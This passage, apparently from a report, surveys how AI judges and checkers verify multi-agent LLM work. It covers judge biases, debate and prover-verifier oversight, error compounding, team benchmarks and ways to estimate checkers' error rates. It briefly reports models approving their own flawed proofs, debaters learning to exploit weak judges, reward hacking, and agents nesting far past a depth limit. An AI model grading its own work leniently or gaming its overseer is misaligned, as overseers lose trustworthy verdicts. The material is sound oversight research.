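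The judges differed much more on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct and guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct answer in 96.4% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 95.6%, but GPT-4o did so in only 66.7% and Qwen 3 8B in 64.5%. Llama 3.3 70B was among the best judges on MT-Bench and among the worst on JudgeBench, so a judge that shares people's preferences may be poor at finding errors. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some judges might do better in normal use.

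### Position, length and self-preference

To measure position bias, researchers show a judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. Each answer appears first once, so a judge that ignores the order should pick the first position 50% of the time. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 differed from that rate by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Repeating a question with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, partly because it kept favouring the same position.

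These figures need some caution because two of them seem inconsistent. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's rate of choosing one position differed from one half by 5.7 points, but that it changed its verdict on only 7.7% of pairs when the order was swapped. Without ties, a 5.7-point difference requires changed verdicts on at least 11.4% of pairs, because the imbalance can only come from pairs where the same position won both times. The paper's measure of bias probably also reflects something else, such as ties.

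Developers can reduce position bias by running every comparison in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie, which doubles the number of model calls. Position bias doesn't arise when a judge passes or fails one piece of work on its own, but the work's length and the judge's preference for its own work can still influence the verdict.

The evidence on whether AI judges prefer longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's choice and the difference in length (below 0.011 for every judge). That is surprisingly low, since longer answers are often more complete and a good judge should sometimes prefer them. They used only one prompt for comparing answers and don't claim that the bias has gone. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When the longer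 answer really was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, using pairs of answers that had the same meaning but differed in wordiness. It found that these judges were more sensitive to length than to position.

Self-preference is harder to measure, since a judge may choose its own answers because they are better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. If a judge picks its own answers over a rival's 70% of the time, and independent evidence shows that they are better 70% of the time, there is no bias. If they are better only 55% of the time, the judge has a bias of 15 percentage points towards its own answers. MM-JudgeBias found that judges tended to give their own outputs higher scores, but *Judging the Judges* found no consistent preference for a judge's own family of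 models. Self-preference matters in multi-agent systems because the same model often both generates and checks the work.

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models fail to correct errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) cite this result in *VIVA LA VIDA* as a reason to use several different models as judges, and they recorded in detail what happened when they did.

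### A panel that could not approve anything

Their system searches for an informal proof of an open problem in coding theory. Alice has a message, and Bob has to learn it by exchanging bits with her while an adversary erases some of them. The problem is to find the largest fraction of all the bits that can be erased with Bob still able to learn the message. Gupta and colleagues showed in 2022 that one code works when 3/5 of the bits are erased and that no code works when 2/3 are erased, but the exact limit is unknown.

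One model writes a proof attempt, and a coordinator checks only whether it is presented as complete. If it is, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review it, and the system accepts the proof only if all three approve. Another model collects lemmas, smaller results that may help with later attempts, in a library.

Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, with a different model writing the proofs each time. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Of 37 attempts, 12 were presented as complete and went to the judges, but none got three approvals.

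In ten of the 12 cases, the Claude judge had not given a verdict. Eight times the code couldn't read a verdict from its reply, and twice the request to the model returned an error. The system stored each failure as a refusal to approve, and a single refusal was enough to block a proof, so no proof could have passed in those ten cases. The runs finished normally, and the stored results looked the same as genuine rejections.

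Treating an error as a rejection keeps unchecked proofs out, and requiring unanimity reduces false accepts. But with both rules in place, at most one correct proof in six can pass if the Claude judge returns an error as often on correct proofs as it did on these. This did not change any result here, because the GPT judge reviewed all 12 attempts and rejected every one.

The Gemini judge approved three attempts that the GPT judge rejected. Each claimed that the limit is exactly 2/3, which could be true only if codes can get arbitrarily close to 2/3 without reaching it. With Gemini as its only judge, the system would have announced a solution three times. Gemini had written 10 of the 12 attempts, so it approved at least one of its own. The study can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of getting any second opinion, or of not letting a model grade its own work.

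The system extracted lemmas for its library from the judges' reviews as well as from the proofs, and 24 of the 93 came from reviews of rejected arguments. One lemma states that p = 3/7 follows from the equation p = 1/2 − p/6. The algebra is right, but a reviewer may write down such an equation only to show that a proof fails. Without that context, a later agent could mistake the equation for an established fact about the code.

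The extractor took an average of 0.25 lemmas per attempt from the proofs in eight attempts where a test prompt had told the model to invent an argument, compared with 3.82 from genuine attempts. But nobody had planned for misleading material in the reviews. Of the 1,469 answers that agents received from the library, 174 cited at least one lemma from a review. Most of these 174 went to the run in which GPT-5.4 wrote the proofs. That run had produced no reviews of its own but shared a library with the other two runs.

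The system was also supposed to stop agents from calling further agents more than five levels deep, but this safeguard failed silently in two runs. The Claude run reached 8 levels and the Gemini run 108, while the GPT run stayed within the limit.

The study covers one problem and 12 verdicts, too few to estimate how often any of this happens elsewhere. No expert examined the three disputed proofs, so nobody has confirmed that the GPT judge was right to reject them. The 24 lemmas may be true, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether they harmed later attempts. The technical fault is real whether or not the mathematics is correct, though its cause remains uncertain. Xu and colleagues suggest recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and alerting the operator, which would let the system retry or ask a person.

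### The same decisions checked by code and by a model

Ignoring missing verdicts is also risky. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treated an unreadable verdict from its judge as no objection, because a monitor that produces no verdict would not stop anything. The paper's direct comparison between a judge and a program is more useful.

An agent in the system reads a business request and records each mandatory requirement as a quotation with a small formula, such as a cap on the sum of two settings. Other agents propose values for the settings, and the last one makes the decision. The program then evaluates every formula. The judge receives the same requirements and decision, and answers pass or flag. In the main experiment, the agents and the judge used Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters.

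Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the program caught 48 (78.7%) and the judge caught 36 (59.0%), so the judge passed 41% of the bad decisions. Of 28 decisions that met every requirement, the judge wrongly flagged 12 more than the program did, so it passed at most 16 (57%). A pass from this judge therefore multiplied the odds that a decision was correct by at most 1.4 (57% divided by 41%). This figure is rough because the bad decisions came from runs in which an attacker interfered and the good ones came from runs without an attacker.

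The program applied its formulas exactly but missed 13 bad decisions because a model had written the list of requirements, and the list was sometimes wrong. When Chen and colleagues supplied a correct list, no bad decision got through. A program check can thus depend on a model's judgement where few people would look for it.

The comparison favours the program in some ways. The researchers designed every requirement so that a formula could express it, which is often impossible for real business rules. They also used only one prompt for the judge and did not try a stronger model. Two other models made too few errors to test the difference. With gpt-oss-20b, only four decisions broke a requirement, and the program and the judge caught the same number. With Gemma 4 12B, 11 decisions did, and the program caught two more than the judge, which could easily be chance.

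Code is still the obvious choice for checking any requirement it can express. A code check takes microseconds, whereas using an AI judge increased total token use by about half.

### Judges that run checks

The judge in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, which runs its own checks on the finished files, divides the work among six model roles.

One model breaks the agent's account of its work into claims. Another reads the task and basic information about the files as they were before the agent started, then lists the conditions that a correct result must meet. This second model never sees the agent's account, so the account can't lead it to accept an easier goal, such as passing the tests that came with the task. A critic then looks for wrong results that would meet the conditions and correct results that would fail them. Three more models propose a check for each condition, run it and review the evidence.

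Ordinary code computes the verdict from the evidence. It never counts a crashed check as a pass, and it records crashes separately from checks that found an error. The possible verdicts include "unverified" as well as "refuted", which avoids the confusion in Viva La Vida.

The study compared this judge with one that scores transcripts, both using GPT-5.6 Luna. On the 36 tasks where some of the five attempts were right and some wrong, the judge that ran checks got credit for 30 and the transcript judge for 24. However, the scoring rule may inflate the first result. The judge that ran checks rates attempts on a short scale from refuted to verified, so several can tie for first place, and the study gave credit if any of those was correct. Under this rule, a judge that rated every attempt the same would get full marks.

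A second experiment avoids this objection. An agent worked on tasks with and without the judge, which checked the agent's claims along the way and returned counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software security) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

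On one FrontierMath problem, the agent gave the same wrong number in both conditions. It differed from the correct value by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The judge refuted it with an analytical argument, and the agent then corrected its answer. The correction relied on evidence that the agent had not produced itself, which the models in Huang and colleagues' work lacked.

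Some of the gain may come from extra effort. On two of the benchmarks, the system sent an agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a sufficient verdict, and the whole process took about ten times as long. Each task ran only once in each condition. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks only with the judge and six only without it, so chance and possibly bad advice also affected the results.

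The judge still made mistakes when it ran checks, getting six of the 36 tasks wrong in the comparison of attempts. On two, it accepted a wrong attempt because its checks relied on files that the agent had produced. On another two, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read a phrase in the task too literally. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check, in one case because the check needed an image-processing model that wasn't available.

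### Arguing before a weaker judge

If a judge can't check a whole piece of work, another model may be able to point out where to look. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may know much less than either of them. The idea is that finding and checking one flaw can be much easier than assessing everything.

Suppose an agent claims that the 1,024 entries in a ledger add up to a certain total, and the judge only has time to look up one entry. A second agent disputes the total. The first agent must then state a total for each half of the ledger, and the two totals must add up to the original one. If the original total is false, at least one of the new totals is also false, and the second agent disputes that one. They repeat this on the disputed half until, after ten rounds, a single entry remains, and the judge looks it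 up. If the original total was correct and the first agent answered truthfully throughout, the second agent ends up disputing a correct entry and loses.

The judge never adds anything up. It needs only one agent to find the error, and it doesn't have to identify the honest agent in advance. This also helps with claims that something is absent, such as a claim that a proof has no flaws, because an opponent who disagrees can point to a flaw.

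*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a formal result that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It includes NP and co-NP, so it covers questions such as whether a very large Sudoku has no solution.

Optimal play is a demanding assumption, since finding the best move may take a huge amount of computation. Elasky and colleagues report that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a protocol in 2023 in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with exponentially more. A dishonest agent could still deliberately construct an obfuscated argument, in which the error is hard to locate. The honest agent can always find the false half of the ledger by adding it up, but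 in a long argument about a drug's safety, it may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which of a hundred steps fails. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another protocol in 2025 to reduce this risk.

Experiments have also given mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so part of the benefit came from quoting useful passages. Many studies compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate when researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that assigning answers this way makes the baseline artificially weak, because a real assistant usually argues for the answer it believes.

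Their own experiment removed that handicap. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. In both conditions, the judge was a weaker model that could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The experiment used five pairs of stronger and weaker models.

Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct ones it rejected stayed about the same. In the other two, debate made no difference.

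Pairs of critic and judge succeeded only when the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Judges in the successful pairs worked through the problem themselves in at least 78% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With gpt-oss-20b as judge, that share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, because the judge usually summarised the critic's objection without checking it.

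The critic's first statement produced almost all the gain, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. A system that needs to produce only one verdict may therefore need only an independent critique before the judge decides. Five pairs are too few to show that the two conditions hold generally. The gain for one pair also dropped from 14 to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt. Programs could check the answers to all the tasks, which let the researchers measure the judge's performance but also means that nobody would need debate for these tasks in practice.

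Humans may benefit more than models from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people and models choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The study included 507 people across all conditions. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% to 48.8%). Guessing gives 50%, so debate moved people from worse than chance to slightly better, which is useful but doesn't make them reliable judges.

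Debate helped GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop might be due to chance. The comparison with people is uneven because these models could already answer most of the questions correctly and had much less room to improve. Groups of model judges did not do significantly better either. When copies of the same model deliberated, a minority that was right abandoned its answer more often than a minority that was wrong. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, which is some evidence for mixing models when judges talk to each other.

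The gap in ability between the judge and the models it oversees also matters. Elasky and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight game in 2025 and found that debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but that success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger. Debate may therefore only delay the point at which a judge can no longer keep up.

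Training can make a generator's work easier for a weak checker to evaluate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, among the methods for overseeing stronger systems. In these games, a prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, and the training rewards depend on the result. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way in 2024 to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that such training aims for reasoning that is easy to follow, which doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

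Debate can also provide training rewards. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly, compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge, accuracy on mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A debater that has learned which mistakes a judge makes can win even when an honest opponent points out the flaw in its argument. Voudouris and colleagues showed in theory that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors, and argued that juries of different judges may reduce the risk.

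## What happens to quality when checking is weak or absent?

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent completes the task correctly 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the success rate rises to 92%.

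A single check at the end does almost as well on a task this short. Suppose it catches four out of five failed runs and never rejects a correct one, and the system starts again after each rejection. Then 91% of accepted results are correct. On a 100-step task with the same final check, only 43% of accepted results are correct, and each accepted result takes more than three full runs. With a check after every step, 67% of accepted results are correct.

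Assuming that errors are independent can make the estimated success rate too low or too high. Errors often cluster in hard tasks. If the error rate per step is 4% on half the tasks and zero on the rest, the average is still 2%, but 72% of unchecked 20-step tasks succeed, instead of the 67% expected if every step had a 2% error rate. Agents may also make more errors as a run gets longer, which would make the estimate too high. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, cites web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. A constant 98% success rate per step is therefore probably too optimistic for long runs.

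An unchecked error can also gain credibility as it moves through a system. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability even though its later stages never checked whether the evidence they received had any substance. In the proof-search system with three judges, agents cited stored lemmas that came from reviews of rejected arguments.

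### Agent teams on a fixed budget

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four team arrangements described earlier: independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. Each team member therefore had fewer turns than an agent working alone.

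The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for three of the arrangements. For example, +81% on Finance Agent means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
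| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The results range from +80.8% to −70.0%, with an average of −0.3% over all teams and benchmarks. Much of the range is due to the kind of task. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while others looked at regulatory news and the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the item. A centralized team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

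The independent teams joined their outputs without comparing them, so the gap between their scores and those of the centralized teams gives a rough idea of how much checking helps. Centralized teams did better on five of the six benchmarks. But checking can't explain the whole gap, because an orchestrator also plans the work and hands it out over as many as five rounds. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are also imprecise because each model attempted only 20 tasks per arrangement, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way on a single model's score.

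The kinds of error give more direct evidence. Kim and colleagues found that teams with some form of cross-checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer on the financial tasks, where the outputs were structured numbers. Independent teams made 4.6% more than a single agent. The largest improvement was in how often agents omitted facts they had already established, which was 8.3% in centralized teams and 24.1% in independent ones. Arithmetic errors fell less, from 23.2% to 18.3%. Hybrid teams, whose agents also exchanged messages directly, had more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralized teams.

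### Do errors multiply 17 times?

Kim and colleagues also report an error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized, with a single agent at 1. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates. The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks overall, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often.

The study measures amplification in two ways. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates imply 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three kinds of team. The 17.2 figure is trace-level amplification, which estimates, from the tokens in the record of each run, how much extra work coordination failures between agents cause.

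This second measure is hard to interpret. The independent teams had the highest amplification, yet they had no coordination failures, because their agents never communicated. Kim and colleagues also describe the 17.2 as individual mistakes reaching the final output, which is different from extra work. If mistakes reached the output 17 times as often, the factual error rate should have risen by far more than 4.6%.

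If n agents each make an error with probability e, nobody checks their work, and any error spoils the joint result, the team can fail at most n times as often as one agent. This is because the chance that at least one agent errs can't exceed n × e, whether or not the errors are independent. With three agents and independent errors at 2% each, the team fails 5.9% of the time, or 2.9 times as often as one agent. With independent errors at 50% each, it fails 87.5% of the time, or only 1.75 times as often.

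The independent teams had three agents, so this bound would be 3, far below 17.2. These don't conflict, because the bound applies to the chance of failure and the trace-level figure to extra work. The bound also fails if working together creates new errors, such as misread messages. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) offers a theorem on error amplification and three others about teams of agents, but claims only that their qualitative predictions are consistent with published benchmarks. Until researchers agree on what amplification measures, we can't expect a theory to match the published numbers.

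Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict success rates from the language model's capability, the task and the measures of coordination. Amplification had a coefficient of 0.014 with a p-value of 0.658, so a coefficient at least that far from zero would be common even if amplification had no effect. They conclude that overhead and efficiency explain the differences between arrangements better than amplification does, but neither had a significant effect on its own.

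The model probably can't show whether amplification matters. The researchers gave each arrangement a single value for each of five measures (amplification, overhead, efficiency, redundancy and message density) and used those values for every benchmark. Five arrangements can differ in only four independent ways, which isn't enough to separate the effects of five measures. The coefficient is therefore weak evidence that amplification doesn't matter, and the 17.2 is also weak evidence for the opposite conclusion.

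The full model explains about 37% of the variation in success rates on held-out data. A simpler version that uses only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the coordination measures add very little. The full model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But for three newer language models tested on web research, it predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best, and a centralized or decentralized team did better each time.

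### How often poor checking is to blame

Success rates alone don't show what went wrong during a run. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) catalogued failures by reading the records of 150 runs from five multi-agent systems. The records averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and six experts each spent over 20 hours studying them. The experts started without a fixed list of failures and grouped what they found into types.

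Three annotators separately labelled failures in the same runs, five runs at a time, then discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then applied the definitions to all 1,642 runs from seven systems. It found 77% of the failures that experts had marked, and about 83% of its labels matched theirs.

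The catalogue has 14 types of failure. The shares below are percentages of all the failures labelled, and they add up to about 100.

| Category | Types of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4), disobeying the task description (11.8), losing earlier context (2.8), disobeying an assigned role (1.5) | 44.2 |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2), drifting off the task (7.4), assuming instead of asking (6.8), resetting the conversation (2.2), ignoring another agent's input (1.9), withholding information (0.85) | 32.4 |
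| Verification | Incorrect verification (9.1), missing or incomplete verification (8.2), stopping too early (6.2) | 23.5 |

Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification makes up 17.3% of the labelled failures. Other papers give different shares. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 21.3% for the verification category, citing an analysis of just over 200 runs. *Maat* (2026), which proposes rule-based checks for agent workflows, omits the frequencies of individual failure types because they changed between revisions.

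The 17.3% doesn't measure how many failed tasks would succeed with better checking. A run can contain several failures, and the labels don't identify which one caused the task to fail. Better checks could also catch many failures in the other categories. For example, ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, was asked for a word game with a new random word each day and no fixed word list. It wrote a program with a fixed list. That counts as disobeying the task description, but a reviewer who compared the program with the request would have noticed it.

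Two of the systems with explicit checkers, ChatDev and MetaGPT, generally had fewer failures than the others. But many checkers, even when told to verify thoroughly, only confirmed that the code compiled or looked for leftover "to do" comments. A chess program from ChatDev passed its reviews but had bugs when it ran, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues also changed ChatDev while keeping the same model, GPT-4o. One agent had been ending conversations without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check of the finished program against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%. ChatDev still failed often after the changes. The results suggest that checking against the goal can help more than changing the agents' roles, but the test was probably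 small. The gains match three and five extra successes out of 32 tasks, so the difference may be only two tasks.

Most of the runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or older and smaller models, so the shares may be different today. They may also differ between kinds of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems in the catalogue shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When agents keep separate private records, some types of failure can't occur, such as losing the shared conversation history. Other types become possible, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a capability the task needs.

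### Work that has no cheap check

In IT operations, a company can often test a diagnosis only by acting on it, and a wrong repair can make an outage worse. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search logs and measurements for the cause of IT incidents. They ran each agent several times on each incident and measured Pass@k, the share of incidents it diagnosed correctly in at least one run, and Majority@k, the share it diagnosed correctly in most runs.

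The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 89% on the first measure and 74% on the second, and it was right in every run on only 51% of incidents. The gap between the two measures reached 32 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With an easy and accurate check, a system could keep trying until a diagnosis passed and score close to the higher figure. Without one, it can run the agent several times and take the most common answer, which scores close to the lower figure. The gap is therefore an estimate of how much accuracy is lost without the check.

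These scores call for some caution because Jha and colleagues also report that the best agent of the same general design achieved a recall of only 13.8% on a single attempt. An agent that is right most of the time on 74% of incidents would succeed on more than a third of single attempts, so the two figures must come from different measures or set-ups.

Most of the failures happened because the agents never collected the relevant evidence, and few happened because they ignored evidence they had. A model judge that reads only the evidence an agent gathered would probably miss the same causes. Reordering the investigation so that the agent followed the path from symptom to cause, without adding information, improved Majority@k by 14% to 70%, depending on the model.

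Jha and colleagues responded by making the search more systematic. An ordinary program selects which part of the IT system to examine next, and a language model labels that part as the origin of the problem, a symptom or healthy. When a label changes, the program prompts the model to reassess the neighbouring parts.

In one example, a sale sends a surge of traffic through a chain of services until the database at the end runs out of memory. An agent that stopped at the database would blame it, and staff would restart it without dealing with the traffic. Messages from the other services let the system revise that first diagnosis. On average, this design scored seven times as high as the ordinary agents on a version of Majority@k that also counts partly correct diagnoses. Nothing confirms the final diagnosis, so the check is still missing, but the agents' mistakes depend less on where they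 happened to look first.

Choosing among several attempts is also hard without a reliable check. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a test of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results, partly because the agents often couldn't tell which of their attempts had solved the task. Extra attempts did help Weaver, because its checkers ranked them well.

Results are better when someone can write the requirements as formal rules. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips with many constraints, GPT-4's plans met all the constraints only 0.6% of the time, although they met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models raised the rate to about 10%. Adding outside critics and formal verifiers, which are programs that check a plan against the rules, raised it to about 65%. Some of that gain may come from the critics or the extra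 attempts rather than the verifiers, and about a third of the plans still failed.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Checks use time and computing that could go to the task itself. In the earlier 20-step task, a system without checks runs about 30 steps for each correct result (20 / 0.67). With checks that repair four errors in five, 92% of results are correct. The system then does the same amount of work per correct result as it would without checks if each check takes about 38% as much work as a step. If checks take more than that, each correct result requires more work than it would without them.

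If the agent gets 99.5% of steps right, the limit falls to about 8% of a step, because there are fewer errors to catch. This calculation leaves out the harm a wrong result does to whoever receives it. When that harm is large, as in IT repairs, a check above this limit can still be worthwhile.

Kim and colleagues found that on Terminal-Bench, centralized teams took several times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded 19% less often, while independent teams did about as well as a single agent. Over all benchmarks, centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but got roughly a third as many successes per token. They must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, so the study's equal budgets probably left out the messages between agents. A comparison that counted those messages would favour single agents more.

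The judge described earlier that ran its own checks raised success on Terminal-Bench, though without a matched budget. It tested the finished files directly, whereas an orchestrator in a centralized team mainly reads what its agents report. The comparison is loose because the models differed, but it suggests that the value of a check depends more on the evidence it uses than on whether the system has a supervisor.

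A stronger orchestrator doesn't seem to make up for weaker workers. Kim and colleagues built centralized teams for web research from a strong and a weak model of the same company. The team solved 19% of tasks when GPT-5 directed GPT-5 nano and 21% with the roles reversed. Putting the weak model in charge of the strong one also raised the score from 37% to 42% with Anthropic's models and from 18% to 23% with Google's. On 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance, but the team with strong workers scored higher in all three comparisons. Teams made up entirely of the strong model scored 34%, 43% and 37%, respectively.

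Kim and colleagues conclude from the whole study that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This fits the arithmetic above, and the rule matched 94% of the model and benchmark pairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The exact threshold is less certain. They calculated it from two coefficients in their statistical model. The coefficient for the number of agents is indistinguishable from zero. The other, which describes how the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent improves, loses significance (its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105) once the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark.

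The coefficient for the single agent's success rate does survive, but it mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams. Workbench is an exception to the rule, because decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded on 62.9% of tasks.

Many agents sharing one checker can also slow a system down. Suppose each agent finishes a piece of work every 30 minutes and the checker needs three minutes for each piece. The checker can keep up with ten agents. With 16, work arrives at 32 pieces an hour and the checker handles 20, so the queue grows by 12 an hour. If the checker rejects half the work, agents must resubmit it, and the system accepts at most ten pieces an hour however many agents it has. Human reviewers face the same limit and take far longer to review each piece.

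Adding checkers removes the queue for checking only if the checkers can work separately. Two changes to the same program may each pass their tests but fail when combined, so someone still has to test them together. Tests that every agent can run itself avoid much of the waiting, which is one reason Carlini's agents could build a compiler without an orchestrator.

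## How does one test a checker and trace a failure to its source?

Developers can't see a checker's false-accept rate in normal operation, because a wrong answer that passes looks the same as a correct one. To estimate the rate, they need outputs whose correctness they know from another source. When a run fails, they also need to find where it went wrong and whether a checker should have caught the mistake.

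### Estimating the error rates

The most direct way to test a checker is with an adjudicated sample, in which someone more reliable, such as a specialist with plenty of time, decides whether each output is correct without seeing the checker's verdict. If most outputs are correct, a plain random sample contains few wrong ones, so it is more efficient to sample accepted and rejected work separately. For example, if a checker accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs, specialists might review 300 of the accepted ones and all 100 rejected ones.

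| Checker's verdict | Outputs | Reviewed | Wrong among those reviewed | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 900 | 300 | 6 | 18 |
| Reject | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The checker accepted 18 of the roughly 88 wrong outputs, a false-accept rate of about 20%. It rejected 30 of the 912 correct outputs, a false-reject rate of 3.3%. Although 98% of the outputs it accepted are correct, it missed about one error in five. The 20% is rough because it rests on only six wrong outputs, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 35%.

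The number of wrong outputs in the sample limits how low a false-accept rate a test can establish. If those outputs are a random sample of the generator's errors, a checker with a false-accept rate of a catches all n of them with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. For a = 1% and n = 300, that is 4.9%, so a developer who sees no misses in 300 wrong outputs can say with 95% confidence that the false-accept rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. A sample of 30 wrong outputs therefore gives a limit of about 10%, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the developer must adjudicate about 6,000 outputs to find 300 wrong ones.

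Developers can avoid most of that work by planting errors. They take correct outputs, introduce known mistakes and count how many the checker catches. In a small pilot reported in *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) used a program to make slight changes to 100 reference solutions to Python problems, such as swapping an operator or moving a limit by one, so that the code still ran but failed its tests. A majority vote of three Claude models caught 98% of the planted bugs.

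The same panel would probably do worse on a generator's own errors. Planted bugs are isolated slips in otherwise sound code, whereas a generator's mistakes often come from misunderstanding the task and may look right to a checker with similar training. Real errors from another generator are also a poor substitute. In the experiments by Rajput and colleagues, the same checker passed 12% of one generator's wrong answers and 55% of another's. Developers therefore have to measure the rate for the generator they use, and measure it again when they change generators.

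Planted items still help find faults, because a checker that misses an obvious planted error can't be trusted with subtle ones. Correct work is worth planting too. In the proof search described earlier, sending the panel a few short, correct proofs before the runs began would probably have exposed the Claude judge's missing verdicts.

### Two verdicts on the same output

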